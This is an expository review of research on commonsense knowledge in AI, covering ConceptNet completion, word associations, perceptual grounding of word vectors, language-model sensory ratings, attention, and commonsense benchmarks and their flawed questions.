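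Programs that complete knowledge graphs try to learn such inferences from the recorded facts. They give each possible fact a probability of being true, so they could in principle extend ConceptNet without more volunteers. A neural network had reached an F-score of about 0.89 on this task, but in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion*, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) suspected that the test was too easy.

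The program learns from 100,000 ConceptNet facts. It is tested on other facts with high ConceptNet confidence scores, mixed with false ones made by random swaps. In a sample of the true test facts, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that 65% were minor rewordings of training facts with the same relation, such as (egg, IsA, food) when the training data had (egg, IsA, type of food). Another 22% were minor rewordings with a different relation. Only 2% had no directly related fact in the training data.

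They then used word vectors to measure how far each test fact was from the nearest training fact, and divided the test facts into thirds by that distance. They also tested two simpler programs. One adds separate scores for how well the two concepts go together and how well each fits the relation. The other leaves out the comparison between the concepts, so it can check that "water" is a plausible location and that a fish is something that can have a location, but not that fish live in water.

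| F-score | Nearest third | Middle third | Farthest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Sum of three pairwise scores | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| No comparison between the concepts | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

A program does nearly as well on facts close to the training data without checking whether the two concepts belong together. That check matters much more for new facts. On these, the network also loses most of its advantage and does worse than the simpler sum.

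The programs did even worse with candidate facts from Wikipedia. Two students rated the network's top 100 choices on a five-point scale, and the average rating fell from 2.47 for the candidates nearest to the training data to 1.41 for the farthest. The average for the program that summed pairwise scores fell less, from 2.58 to 2.26, but neither program found many clearly true facts.

The distance measure is crude, and its correlation with people's judgments of novelty was between 0.22 and 0.47. But the fall is large, and the network's score fell similarly, from 0.88 to 0.73, with a random selection of test facts. The false facts were made by random swaps, which mostly produce nonsense, so even a good score on new facts is weak evidence that a program could tell an unusual event from an impossible one.

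### What people think of that ConceptNet leaves out

If programs struggle to add new facts, the graph's gaps matter. In *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021) compared ConceptNet with English word associations from the Small World of Words project, in which over 90,000 people responded to about 12,000 cue words. De Deyne and colleagues used the same kind of data to predict human judgments.

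The English part of ConceptNet lacked more than 40% of the concepts in the associations and had only 15% of the links. The comparison required exact matches of wording, so it exaggerates the difference somewhat. But the missing concepts were not obscure, since only 1.5% of the concepts in the associations were absent from a very large collection of phrases from books, compared with 24% of ConceptNet's. The associations also had a larger share of links with negations, such as "hot" to "not cold", and many links between contrasting concepts.

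Liu and colleagues tested how directly each graph covers everyday situations, using 3,487 short accounts of activities like growing vegetables, which people had written as if explaining them to a child. They extracted word pairs such as "water" and "garden" and found the shortest path between the two words in each graph. Paths were shorter on average in the association graph, which links "water" and "garden" directly, than in ConceptNet, where the same pair is two steps apart. This is partly because the association graph is much denser, and a short path doesn't by itself show that the program has the right relation.

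They also added each graph to ALBERT, a language model from 2019, for answering multiple-choice questions. These are the results with a method that follows paths from the question to each answer:

| | ALBERT alone | With ConceptNet | With word associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.8% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.4% |

ConceptNet has an advantage on CommonsenseQA because people wrote those questions from its facts. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is independent of both ConceptNet and the word-association graph. Still, the differences between the two graphs' results were not statistically significant, even though the associations have no named relations.

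Liu and colleagues tested whether the names of ConceptNet's relations mattered by merging the relations into broader types. Accuracy was highest with seven types or just one, not with the original 17. This may reflect the questions more than the value of named relations, since a program can often pick the right answer by finding which option has the strongest connection to the question.

### Graphs written by language models

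Knowledge now often moves in the opposite direction, from language models into graphs. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracts a graph of cultural common sense from language models. In *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that models have also become a common tool for completing graphs. They warn that these methods rely on the model's implicit knowledge and can spread its errors. To address this, they extract general rules from the graph, put them into words and give them to the model as a guide.

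Graphs in turn provide training material for language models. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method called COM2, which samples chains of facts from common-sense graphs and turns them into short narratives and questions that take several steps to answer. Training on these improved the models' answers to common-sense questions without much human labelling. The chains give the models practice in combining facts, which separate facts would not. But if a language model also wrote the facts, training on them could reinforce its mistakes.

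## Adding perception

A knowledge graph can record that a lemon is yellow, but it connects "yellow" only to other entries, not to the color itself. The psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrated this problem in 1990 with the example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any word refers to. Harnad concluded that at least some words need grounding, a connection to things in the world through perception or action.

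*Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) applies the argument to word vectors. The vector for "knife" is close to the vectors for "blade" and "sharp", but those vectors also encode only relations between words, so nothing in them would let a program label a knife in a photograph. Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar point by imagining an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land, and so could talk sensibly about coconuts without being able to pick one out.

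The argument applies equally to all words, since a dictionary connects "justice" to the world no better than "yellow". It predicts that text-only vectors should be weakest on colour, shape, touch and movement only if we also assume that people learn about these mainly through their bodies and that text contains little of what they learn. Davis and Yee review evidence for the first assumption in *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience*. Some of the brain areas that people use to distinguish similar hues are also active when they think about an object's usual colour. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have more trouble with action words than others their age. But most of these effects are small, and patients with damage to motor areas don't completely lose the ability to identify a hammer.

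The second assumption is more doubtful. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight had concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people. The people with little or no sight presumably learned much of this from what others said.

### Reading the senses from text

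In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) tested what text-only vectors contain. The test used 535 words, each scored on how strongly its concept is connected to each of 65 attributes, such as colour, weight, pain and communication. Utsumi trained a small neural network on 534 of the words to predict these scores from vectors of 300 numbers, tested it on the remaining word, and repeated this for every word.

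Word2vec, trained on 560 million words of American English, produced the best vectors. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.63 for word2vec, 0.55 for GloVe and 0.44 for a PMI table compressed by SVD. Correlations were generally above 0.7 for attributes about causes, thinking, attention and social life, and lower for those about the senses, movement, space and time.

This only partly fits the grounding prediction. Shape, texture, pattern and sound were about as easy to predict as the abstract attributes. Emotions were harder to predict than social attributes, although people often write about their feelings.

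Utsumi also notes as a limitation that most of the scores measure how much an attribute matters, not what its value is. Lemons and limes could both score high for colour, and a network that predicted both scores perfectly might still not distinguish yellow from green. The results are therefore compatible with the poor performance of the classifiers for yellow things.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, ran a much larger test with 34,110 words and phrases from the Lancaster norms, for which 3,500 people rated how much they experience what the words refer to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands and feet. Always guessing the average rating gave a mean squared error of 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network using vectors from word2vec, GloVe or BERT reduced this to 0.016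 or 0.017. With BERT's vectors, it had a lower error than guessing the average on all 11 dimensions.

The errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason conclude that text captures taste and smell well, but the errors may be small because the ratings themselves are low. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) point out in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* that ratings for these two senses are mostly below 1 out of 5. A program that predicted almost no taste or smell for every word would also make small errors.

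### The arrangement of colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether vectors for colour words are arranged like the colours people see. They used data in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names. They placed each name at the average position of its samples in a standard colour space, where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then ranked all the pairs of names by similarity, once in this space and once by their vectors, and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation:

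τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of comparisons on which the two rankings agree, and D is the number on which they disagree. One such comparison is whether red is more similar to orange than to blue. The formula assumes no ties.

| Source of the vectors | τ |
|---|---|
| PMI tables with windows of one to three words | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| fastText (static vectors) | 0.23 |
| ELECTRA (an early language model), best layer | 0.23 |
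| BERT, best layer | 0.24 |

For the two language models, Abdou and colleagues averaged each colour word's contextual vectors over 366 sentences such as "the skirt is red". The match was significantly better than chance for all the vectors in the table except the PMI tables with the two narrowest windows. So text contains some information about how colours look, and static vectors can capture it about as well as BERT. But a τ of 0.23 means the two rankings agree on only about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance.

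A second test gave more impressive figures but is weaker evidence that the vectors reflect how the colours are related. Abdou and colleagues represented each colour sample by the average vector of the names people gave it, then trained a linear formula to predict the sample's position in the colour space. Even with the PMI tables, the formula explained over 70 percentage points more of the variance than it did after they shuffled the positions. However, a new sample that people call "green" resembles the green samples used for training, so random vectors for the 18 names would probably do well too.

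Warm colours matched better than cool ones on average. Colour names that tend to occur in fixed phrases matched worse, perhaps because such phrases often have little to do with colour.

These results are only about how colour words relate to each other. A set of vectors could place "yellow" between "orange" and "green" without connecting it to yellow things such as lemons or taxis.

### Joining images to word vectors

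Researchers can turn a photograph into a vector by running it through a neural network trained to recognise objects and recording the numbers in one of its last layers. The simplest way to add perception to a word is to join the vector of a typical photograph to the end of the word's text vector. If both have length 1, the cosine between two joined vectors is the average of the text cosine and the image cosine:

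cos(joined) = ½ cos(text) + ½ cos(image)

In the toy table of raw counts, the text cosine was 0.98 for lemon and lime and 0.04 for lemon and taxi. Suppose the cosines for their photographs are 0.7 and 0.3 (invented figures). Joining the text and image vectors then gives cosines of 0.84 and 0.17. The lemon and the taxi are closer than they were in the text alone, but someone looking for an object the colour of a lemon would still get a lime, because colour is only one of many features that affect how similar the photographs are.

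Joining vectors also requires a picture for every word, and it is hard to photograph justice. Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) avoid this by using images to adjust the text vectors:

g = tM

Here t is a word's text vector, M is a table of numbers that is the same for every word, and g is the adjusted vector. The program learns M from a collection of about 118,000 photographs, each with five captions. A neural network reads the adjusted vectors of a caption's words in order and tries to predict the vector of the photograph, and the program changes M and the network to reduce the error. It can then apply M to all two million words in the vocabulary, including "sad" and "justice", although it learned M from at most 10,000 words. These are some of the correlations with human ratings:

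| | GloVe | GloVe with images | fastText | fastText with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.496 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.283 | 0.385 | 0.378 | 0.396 |

Shahmohammadi and colleagues also divided the SimLex-999 pairs into four groups by how concrete their words are. They compared their method with Picturebook, which uses the top results of an image search for each word.

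| | Most abstract quarter | Most concrete quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GloVe adjusted with images | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Picturebook | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Picturebook combined with GloVe | 0.37 | 0.57 |

Picturebook helps with words for things people can see and hurts with abstract words, as one would expect from the grounding argument. The adjusted vectors improve results for both. Shahmohammadi and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people ground abstract words indirectly, through their links to concrete ones.

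That may be right, but M could also improve the vectors in ways that have little to do with sight. It changes how much each part of the original vector counts towards the cosine, and GloVe may have had more room for this kind of correction than fastText, which gained much less. Training M on captions paired with the wrong photographs would help separate the two explanations. Images also improved BERT only when it had been trained on a modest amount of text, so large amounts of text apparently replace some of what images add.

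### Ratings from language models

Xu and colleagues compared word ratings from four language models with ratings from people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. For the human ratings, the researchers used the Lancaster norms for six senses and five parts of the body, and the Glasgow norms, from 829 people, for seven other dimensions, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. The sensory and motor comparisons covered 4,442 words. Questions about how much the models experienced things with their senses kept producing replies that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked about human experience instead.

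GPT-4's ratings of words correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for how good or bad a word is, 0.91 for how easy it is to imagine, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. GPT-3.5 (0.90) and Gemini (0.87) also did well at rating how good or bad a word is.

The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as two people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

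| Type of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Xu and colleagues also compared how the models and people arrange words relative to one another, since pasta is more like noodles than like roses, even if pasta and roses both have a strong smell. OpenAI's two models again matched people worst on the motor dimensions. Google's two models matched people about equally badly on the sensory and motor dimensions. The researchers suggest that people seldom describe their movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

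To examine the effect of images, the researchers measured how closely each of the 18 dimensions is related to vision in people's ratings. Ease of imagining is closely related (0.69), while taste is almost unrelated (0.01). GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 in the more visual dimensions, and how visual a dimension was explained 70% of the variation in improvement. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%.

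This is suggestive, but images weren't the only difference between the models in each pair. GPT-4 also improved greatly on taste, which photographs hardly convey. GPT-3.5's average agreement with individual people on taste was 2.8 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was almost level with it. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

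A model that gives poor ratings may still have the information. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that can process images, and its ratings for vision correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08). They then trained it further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On 1,572 test words, the match between the model's arrangement of concepts and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch sensory ratings raised the match on English words to 0.58 and even improved the model's ratings on motor dimensions, which the Dutch ratings didn't include.

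The extra training gave the model no new pictures and no body. It may have taught the model to use information it already had, much as a classifier finds a property in a vector that cosine similarity doesn't reveal. It may also have taught the model how people interpret unfamiliar questions, such as how much they experience an idea with their torso. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less.

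### The same model with and without images

A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from images. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) points out that this is impossible with the leading models, because they learn from several kinds of data from the start and have no text-only versions. So researchers have to use smaller models, and their results conflict.

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared text-only Llama models with versions trained on images, giving both only text to read. The models trained on images gave words concreteness ratings closer to people's, and also gained more on test questions with concrete wording. But *The Grounding Gap* reports that text-only Qwen3 models matched human ratings better than versions that also take images (0.70 to 0.52 for the larger pair and 0.51 to 0.46 for the smaller one). That paper studies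 abstract concepts, where one would expect images to help least, and the paired models may differ in other aspects of their training.

Images can also interfere with what a model learns from text. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reviews entries to a competition for small language models trained on about as much language as a person encounters growing up. Most of the models trained with images did no better than the organisers' own models, and some got worse at language, apparently because captions are a poor sample of language. However, many of the tests measured grammar, whereas *Augustinian BabyLM* argues that images should mainly help a model learn what things are like.

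Results on tests of meaning are also mixed. In *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025) found that training with images helped text models separate words by meaning but didn't help speech models do so. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) cites work by Bavaresco and Fernández in which text-only models captured information about people's experience better than models trained with images.

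### Whether meaning needs perception

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption behind the octopus example, that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. They would also accept postage stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Something is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery.

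If so, researchers can't decide whether a model has meanings by looking at its training data. They have to examine how its internal states relate to each other, as Abdou and colleagues did with colours. Piantadosi and Hill cite that work in support of their view, along with evidence that a few examples are enough to match a language model's arrangement of words to the arrangement found in perception. This is close to Landauer and Dumais's idea that a handful of pictures could connect a whole vocabulary to the world.

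The colour results support a modest version of this view, since text alone gets the arrangement of colours partly right. They don't show that text alone gets all the relations right, and Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it does. Piantadosi and Hill treat appearance and reference as parts of a concept's role that matter for some concepts and not others, and they expect perception to enrich a model's meanings. The poor motor ratings are compatible with this, but they are evidence against the view that the relations in text are already complete.

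Paperno (2022), in *To the Limits of Distributional Semantics and Beyond*, argues that models can learn a great deal about what words mean from text, that images add little, and that facts about particular things often help more than images do. Paperno and colleagues made a game in which players guessed which of two words was missing from sentences. Context was enough for people to tell most pairs apart, but not "hyena" and "jackal" or "baseball" and "basketball". Paperno thinks more text could supply the knowledge needed for such pairs.

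In another project, a standard captioning program wrongly placed a photographed canal near the village of Horton. When researchers gave a program the distance, direction, size and type of nearby places from a database, it correctly named the Grand Union Canal and Hatton. The photograph alone could not have supplied those names. Paperno accepts that images help with spatial relations, but says that text can often supply visual facts such as the colours of objects. The mixed results of training with images fit this position fairly well. The claim about colour is less convincing for word2vec than for language models trained on far more text, since word2vec's vectors gave classifiers little help in finding yellow things.

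Lake and Murphy think both sides need a fuller account of what word meanings are for. People use word meanings to describe what they see, express goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs when someone tells them that dolphins are mammals. A model can predict similarity scores or sensory ratings without being able to do any of these things. It could therefore match every rating in the Lancaster norms and still choose the wrong knife for someone who wants to butter bread.

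Lake and Murphy also show why pictures alone may not be enough. They tested a captioning program that had learned from about 2,750 scenes with umbrellas. It described ordinary umbrellas well but mostly failed with photographs of animals sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers. A separate object-recognition program ranked 1,000 labels for each of these photographs. The median rank for "umbrella" was 181, and for some photographs it ranked below labels such as "volcano" and "walking stick".

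Both programs used designs from 2015 and 2016, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current models. But the programs had the same difficulty that word vectors have with a newspaper held up against the wind. A leaf doesn't look much like an umbrella, and the words seldom share contexts. The two are similar because an animal can hold either one over its head and water runs off both. Lake and Murphy argue that a program needs to represent parts, functions and goals to recognise this, and that images don't show functions and goals directly.

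## From word vectors to language models

In the toy table of counts, "lemon" has the same five numbers whether someone is asking about juice or about colour. Language models take the step that Landauer and Dumais had imagined and let the context change how much each number counts. They begin with a static vector for each word, much as word2vec does, and then recompute it from the rest of the text many times before they predict anything. (Many models split rarer words into pieces and give each piece a vector, but the principle is the same.)

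### Attention

The operation that does most of this is called attention. It is the core of the transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT, the GPT models and nearly all of their successors. The model multiplies each word's current vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training. This gives three new vectors, called the query (q), the key (k) and the value (v). Comparing the query of word i with the key of word j determines how much j influences i:

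aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries, and the sum runs over all the words that word i can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the values:

new vector for word i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose vectors have only two entries, one for animals and one for computers. "Mouse" is (1, 1), "cheese" is (2, 0) and "battery" is (0, 2). For simplicity, the queries, keys and values are the vectors themselves. In "cheese-eating mouse", ignoring "eating", the dot product of "mouse" with itself is 2 and its dot product with "cheese" is also 2, so each gets a weight of ½. The new vector for "mouse" is therefore (1.5, 0.5). In "battery-powered mouse" it is (0.5, 1.5). This one step reduces the cosine between the two occurrences of "mouse" from 1 to 0.6.

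In this example, words influence each other according to how similar they are, but learned tables allow other patterns. A verb's query can match the keys of nouns that might be its subject, even when the words aren't similar. Unlike cosine similarity, the influence can also differ by direction, because the query of "mouse" and the key of "cheese" generally give a different number from the query of "cheese" and the key of "mouse".

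A real model computes many such averages side by side, each with its own tables. These are the attention heads from which Kang and colleagues extracted function vectors. The model adds the results to each word's old vector and passes the sum through a small neural network. These steps make up one layer, and large models have dozens of layers.

### Word order and written steps

A weighted average ignores word order, just as a sum does. Transformers therefore include information about each word's position, which lets attention distinguish the noun before "bites" from the noun after it. In models that generate text, attention also uses only the current word and earlier ones. As a result, "a dog bites a man" and "a man bites a dog" produce different vectors.

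A model that can use word order may still make little use of it. *HellaSwag* (2019) describes testing BERT on SWAG, an earlier test in which a program reads a description of a scene and picks what happens next. When the researchers shuffled the words within each possible ending, BERT's accuracy fell by less than 10%. BERT apparently chose endings mostly by which words fit the scene.

Layers also allow inferences with several steps, since each layer can build on what the last one computed. But a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next word. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. Once the model has written that lemons contain acid, it can draw on those words to work out what acid does to tarnish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026)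 describes a broader shift in this direction, with more of the learning now taking place when people query a model rather than during training.

The steps a language model writes can mislead in the same way as a chain of true facts in a knowledge graph, like the one that led from Mike's matchbook to newsprint. But the model also has the freezing wind and the street in its text and can use them to choose the next step, whereas a graph search follows the same links wherever Mike is.

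### Concepts as regions

A contextual vector can also represent properties as directions, much like the directions that Lepori and colleagues found for impossible and improbable events. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses such directions to define whole concepts. Each attribute m has a direction dₘ and a threshold τₘ, and the probability that a thing with vector v has the attribute is

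σ(α(v · dₘ − τₘ))

where α controls how sharp the boundary is. This is essentially the classifier that researchers used to look for yellow things among static vectors. The new part is that a concept becomes the region where all its attributes hold. If birds can fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and eagles can also hunt, then the region for eagles lies inside the region for birds. (Penguins would fall outside, so it helps that the method works by degrees.)

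Emerson had pointed out that in a vector space it is unclear what would make one vector more general than another. Xiong's answer is a score for how far concept A falls within concept B:

inclusion(A in B) = Σₘ φ(Bₘ) σ(Aₘ) / Σₘ φ(Bₘ), where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ)

Aₘ and Bₘ measure how strongly each concept has attribute m, averaged over several contexts and scaled so that each concept's list of attributes has length 1. The function φ gives more weight to the attributes that B has strongly. Suppose the only attributes are "edible" and "sour", with "lemon" at (0.71, 0.71) and "fruit" at (0.71, −0.71), since fruit in general isn't sour. The score is 0.67 for lemons as fruit but 0.50 for fruit as lemons. The cosine between the two lists is zero in both directions.

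Xiong reports evidence for this arrangement in language models' vectors for animals, plants, food, events and mental processes. However, GPT-4o supplied the list of which things have which attributes, so the evidence partly reflects agreement between language models. The existence of such regions also doesn't show that a model uses them to answer questions.

### Whether language models are still distributional

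Like word2vec, a language model learns by predicting words from their contexts. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) traces these models back to distributional semantics and treats their success as partly vindicating it. On this view, the distributional hypothesis was an idea worth testing rather than a principle to accept or reject in advance, and the results have largely supported it.

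*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) considers distributional semantics insufficient to explain how language models behave. It doesn't dispute how the models learn, and quotes the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's view that they carry out distributional semantics by prediction instead of by explicit counts. It prefers inferential semantics, in which a word's meaning lies in the inferences it supports. Knowing what "lemon" means, for example, includes knowing that a lemon is a fruit and not a vehicle.

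The size of the context matters more here than the difference between counting and predicting, because Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec's predictions amount to a table of counts. Word2vec's context is a single nearby word, so a computer can store a count for every pair that occurs. A language model uses all the preceding text as context, and most passages longer than a few words never occur twice, so a table of counts is useless. This is why the model that only counted word sequences couldn't separate impossible events from improbable ones. A language model has to learn regularities that apply to new passages.

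A language model learns from distributional evidence, but it does much more with contexts than measure how similar words are. Its successes therefore support Emerson's broad version of the hypothesis, that contexts carry information about meaning, without showing that common sense follows from the closeness of word vectors.

Such successes are also limited evidence of what models can learn from text alone, because many recent models learn from images and human feedback as well. In the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, models matched people least well on bodily movement. Kennington adds that text is only one part of language. Children learn to speak or sign first, and many languages have no writing system.

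### Wings and passengers

People accept both "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" as general truths. But airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, whereas most of them just happen to carry passengers. Psychologists call the first kind of property principled and the second statistical. The distinction matters in everyday reasoning because an airplane without wings is broken or unfinished, while one without passengers is only empty. The grammar of the two sentences doesn't mark this difference, so some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn it from associations alone.

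Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested the distinction between principled and statistical properties by asking 84 native English speakers to rate 208 general statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). The average rating for airplanes having wings, a principled property, fell only from 2.9 to 2.6 when the statement began "because they are airplanes". For airplanes having passengers, a statistical property, it fell from 1.8 to 0.6. The distinction remained after the researchers controlled for people's ratings of how common each property is and how strongly it suggests the category.

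The researchers then took vectors from six language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and computed the cosine between each thing and each property. These models produce only contextual vectors, so the researchers removed the seven strongest patterns of variation to get closer to a word's general meaning. The cosines were higher for principled properties than for statistical ones. But principled properties are also more common, and the difference mostly disappeared in all six models when the researchers controlled for that. The cosines reflected how often things have a property, but largely not whether they have it because of the kind of thing they are.

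GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can answer questions, so Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan asked them to rate the statements on the same scale as people. GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two kinds of property once the researchers controlled for how common each property is, but GPT-4's separated them clearly. The researchers also compared each model with people's "because" ratings, item by item:

| Source of the scores | Correlation with people |
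|---|---|
| Cosines from the six models | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5's ratings | 0.49 |
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.61 |

The jump from 0.28 to 0.49 is hard to interpret because the method changed along with the model. A cosine compares "airplanes" with "have wings" and leaves out "because", whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given the whole sentence. BERT was not tested with the question, and no cosines were computed for GPT-4, though they might look much like BERT's. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is cleaner because both were given the same question, and it suggests that asking directly isn't enough by itself.

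Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan conclude that a system can in principle learn causal models of this kind from language alone. That conclusion is probably too strong to draw from GPT-4, which didn't learn from text alone. Still, the result counts against the claim that a system trained to predict words could never make the distinction.

### Common-sense benchmarks since 2016

Several tests use questions about what happens next or where people keep things, and researchers have run some of these tests on both static vectors and language models.

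In the Story Cloze Test, which dates from 2016, a system chooses between two endings to a story. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) includes a baseline that compares average word2vec vectors, and describes it as essentially an improved way of counting shared words. The method has no information about how one event might follow from another, as Speer and colleagues remark about their own version. Even so, *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) reports that a simple linear model using word vectors and similarity scores gave the best results at the time.

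*CommonsenseQA* (2018) made the wrong answers harder to rule out. For "Where would I not want a fox?", the right answer is "hen house", and the alternatives include "england" and "mountains". Most of the wrong answers have the same ConceptNet relation to the main concept as the right one, so association with foxes doesn't distinguish the right answer from them.

*HellaSwag* takes its scenes from video captions and how-to articles. A language model wrote many false endings for each scene to serve as wrong answers, and the researchers kept those that another program had difficulty distinguishing from the real ending. People then removed any that seemed realistic.

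| | CommonsenseQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 25% |
| Cosine of averaged GloVe vectors | 22.3% | |
| Cosine of averaged Numberbatch vectors | 29.1% | |
| Neural network trained on the test's examples, using GloVe | 32.8% | 31.7% |
| BERT-Large, trained on the test's examples | 55.9% | 47.3% |
| People | 88.9% | 95.6% |

The cosine of GloVe vectors was hardly better than guessing on CommonsenseQA, and training a network on top of the vectors helped only a little. But when random concepts replaced the difficult wrong answers, the trained network with GloVe vectors got 79.1% right, and the cosine of Numberbatch vectors got 54.0%. So similarity can help a program discard answers unrelated to the question, but is of little use for choosing among answers that are all related to it.

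BERT-Large had a milder form of the same problem. In a sample of 100 questions, it got 77.7% right when the wording hinted at the answer but only 23.8% when the answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong answer met one of them. For example, someone who wants something cool and sweet on a hot day could eat ice cream, but the wrong answer "fresh cake" is only sweet.

In 2019, *HellaSwag* estimated by extrapolation that reaching human accuracy on its questions would take a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, on a good graphics processor of the time, unless methods improved. Methods did improve, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reported that a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

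Common-sense tests such as HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA no longer separate the leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, which describes how the company compares new models, listed neither, even among its retired tests. The company's current tests cover office work, coding and research-level science.

SimpleBench is a newer test that was still difficult in 2025. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, and Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes them as trick questions and situations that require an understanding of space, time or social cues. The average human score is based on nine people.

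| | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, June 2025) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | 81.9% |
| People | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI, late 2026) | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, late 2026) | 86.6% |

The earlier scores come from SimpleBench and the two latest from the website Tabbit. Doroshenko, who tracks such records in a newsletter, lists Fable 5 as the new leader in June 2026. The SimpleBench site was once headed "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models", but by November 2026 its creators had crossed out "Still Surpasses".

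A lead of three percentage points is about six questions, and nine people are too few to give a precise human average, so the safer conclusion is that the best models now do about as well as people on these questions. That is still a large change from 2024, when the best model scored half as high as people did.

### Flawed questions

The reliability of scores on these tests depends on the quality of the questions. Chizhov and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Davis, which covered more than 100 common-sense benchmarks and found widespread quality problems. Some examples in *CommonsenseQA* are odd. One question is where you may be if you are buying pork chops at a corner shop, and the official answer is "iowa", while "town" is counted as wrong.

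Chizhov and colleagues had a language model check all 10,042 questions in the public test portion of HellaSwag, and compared a sample of its labels with people's. They found grammar or spelling errors in 31% of the questions and 24% of the right answers. For 8% of the questions, more than one answer was right. In 85%, at least one wrong answer was utterly implausible, such as advice to choose car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

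A program may be able to rule out wrong answers like that without reading the question. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question or replaced it with meaningless filler text, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 got about 70% right without the question and 92% with it. HellaSwag was an attempt to fix the same flaw in its predecessor, SWAG, on which BERT got 86.7% right with the scene and 74.8% without it.

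Recognizing that a seat can't be a choice of vinyl or vinyl takes some sense, so the 70% has some value. But it mostly measures whether a program can recognize coherent text, while the designers wanted to test whether it can tell what follows from a situation. Only the remaining 22 points clearly depend on the situation.

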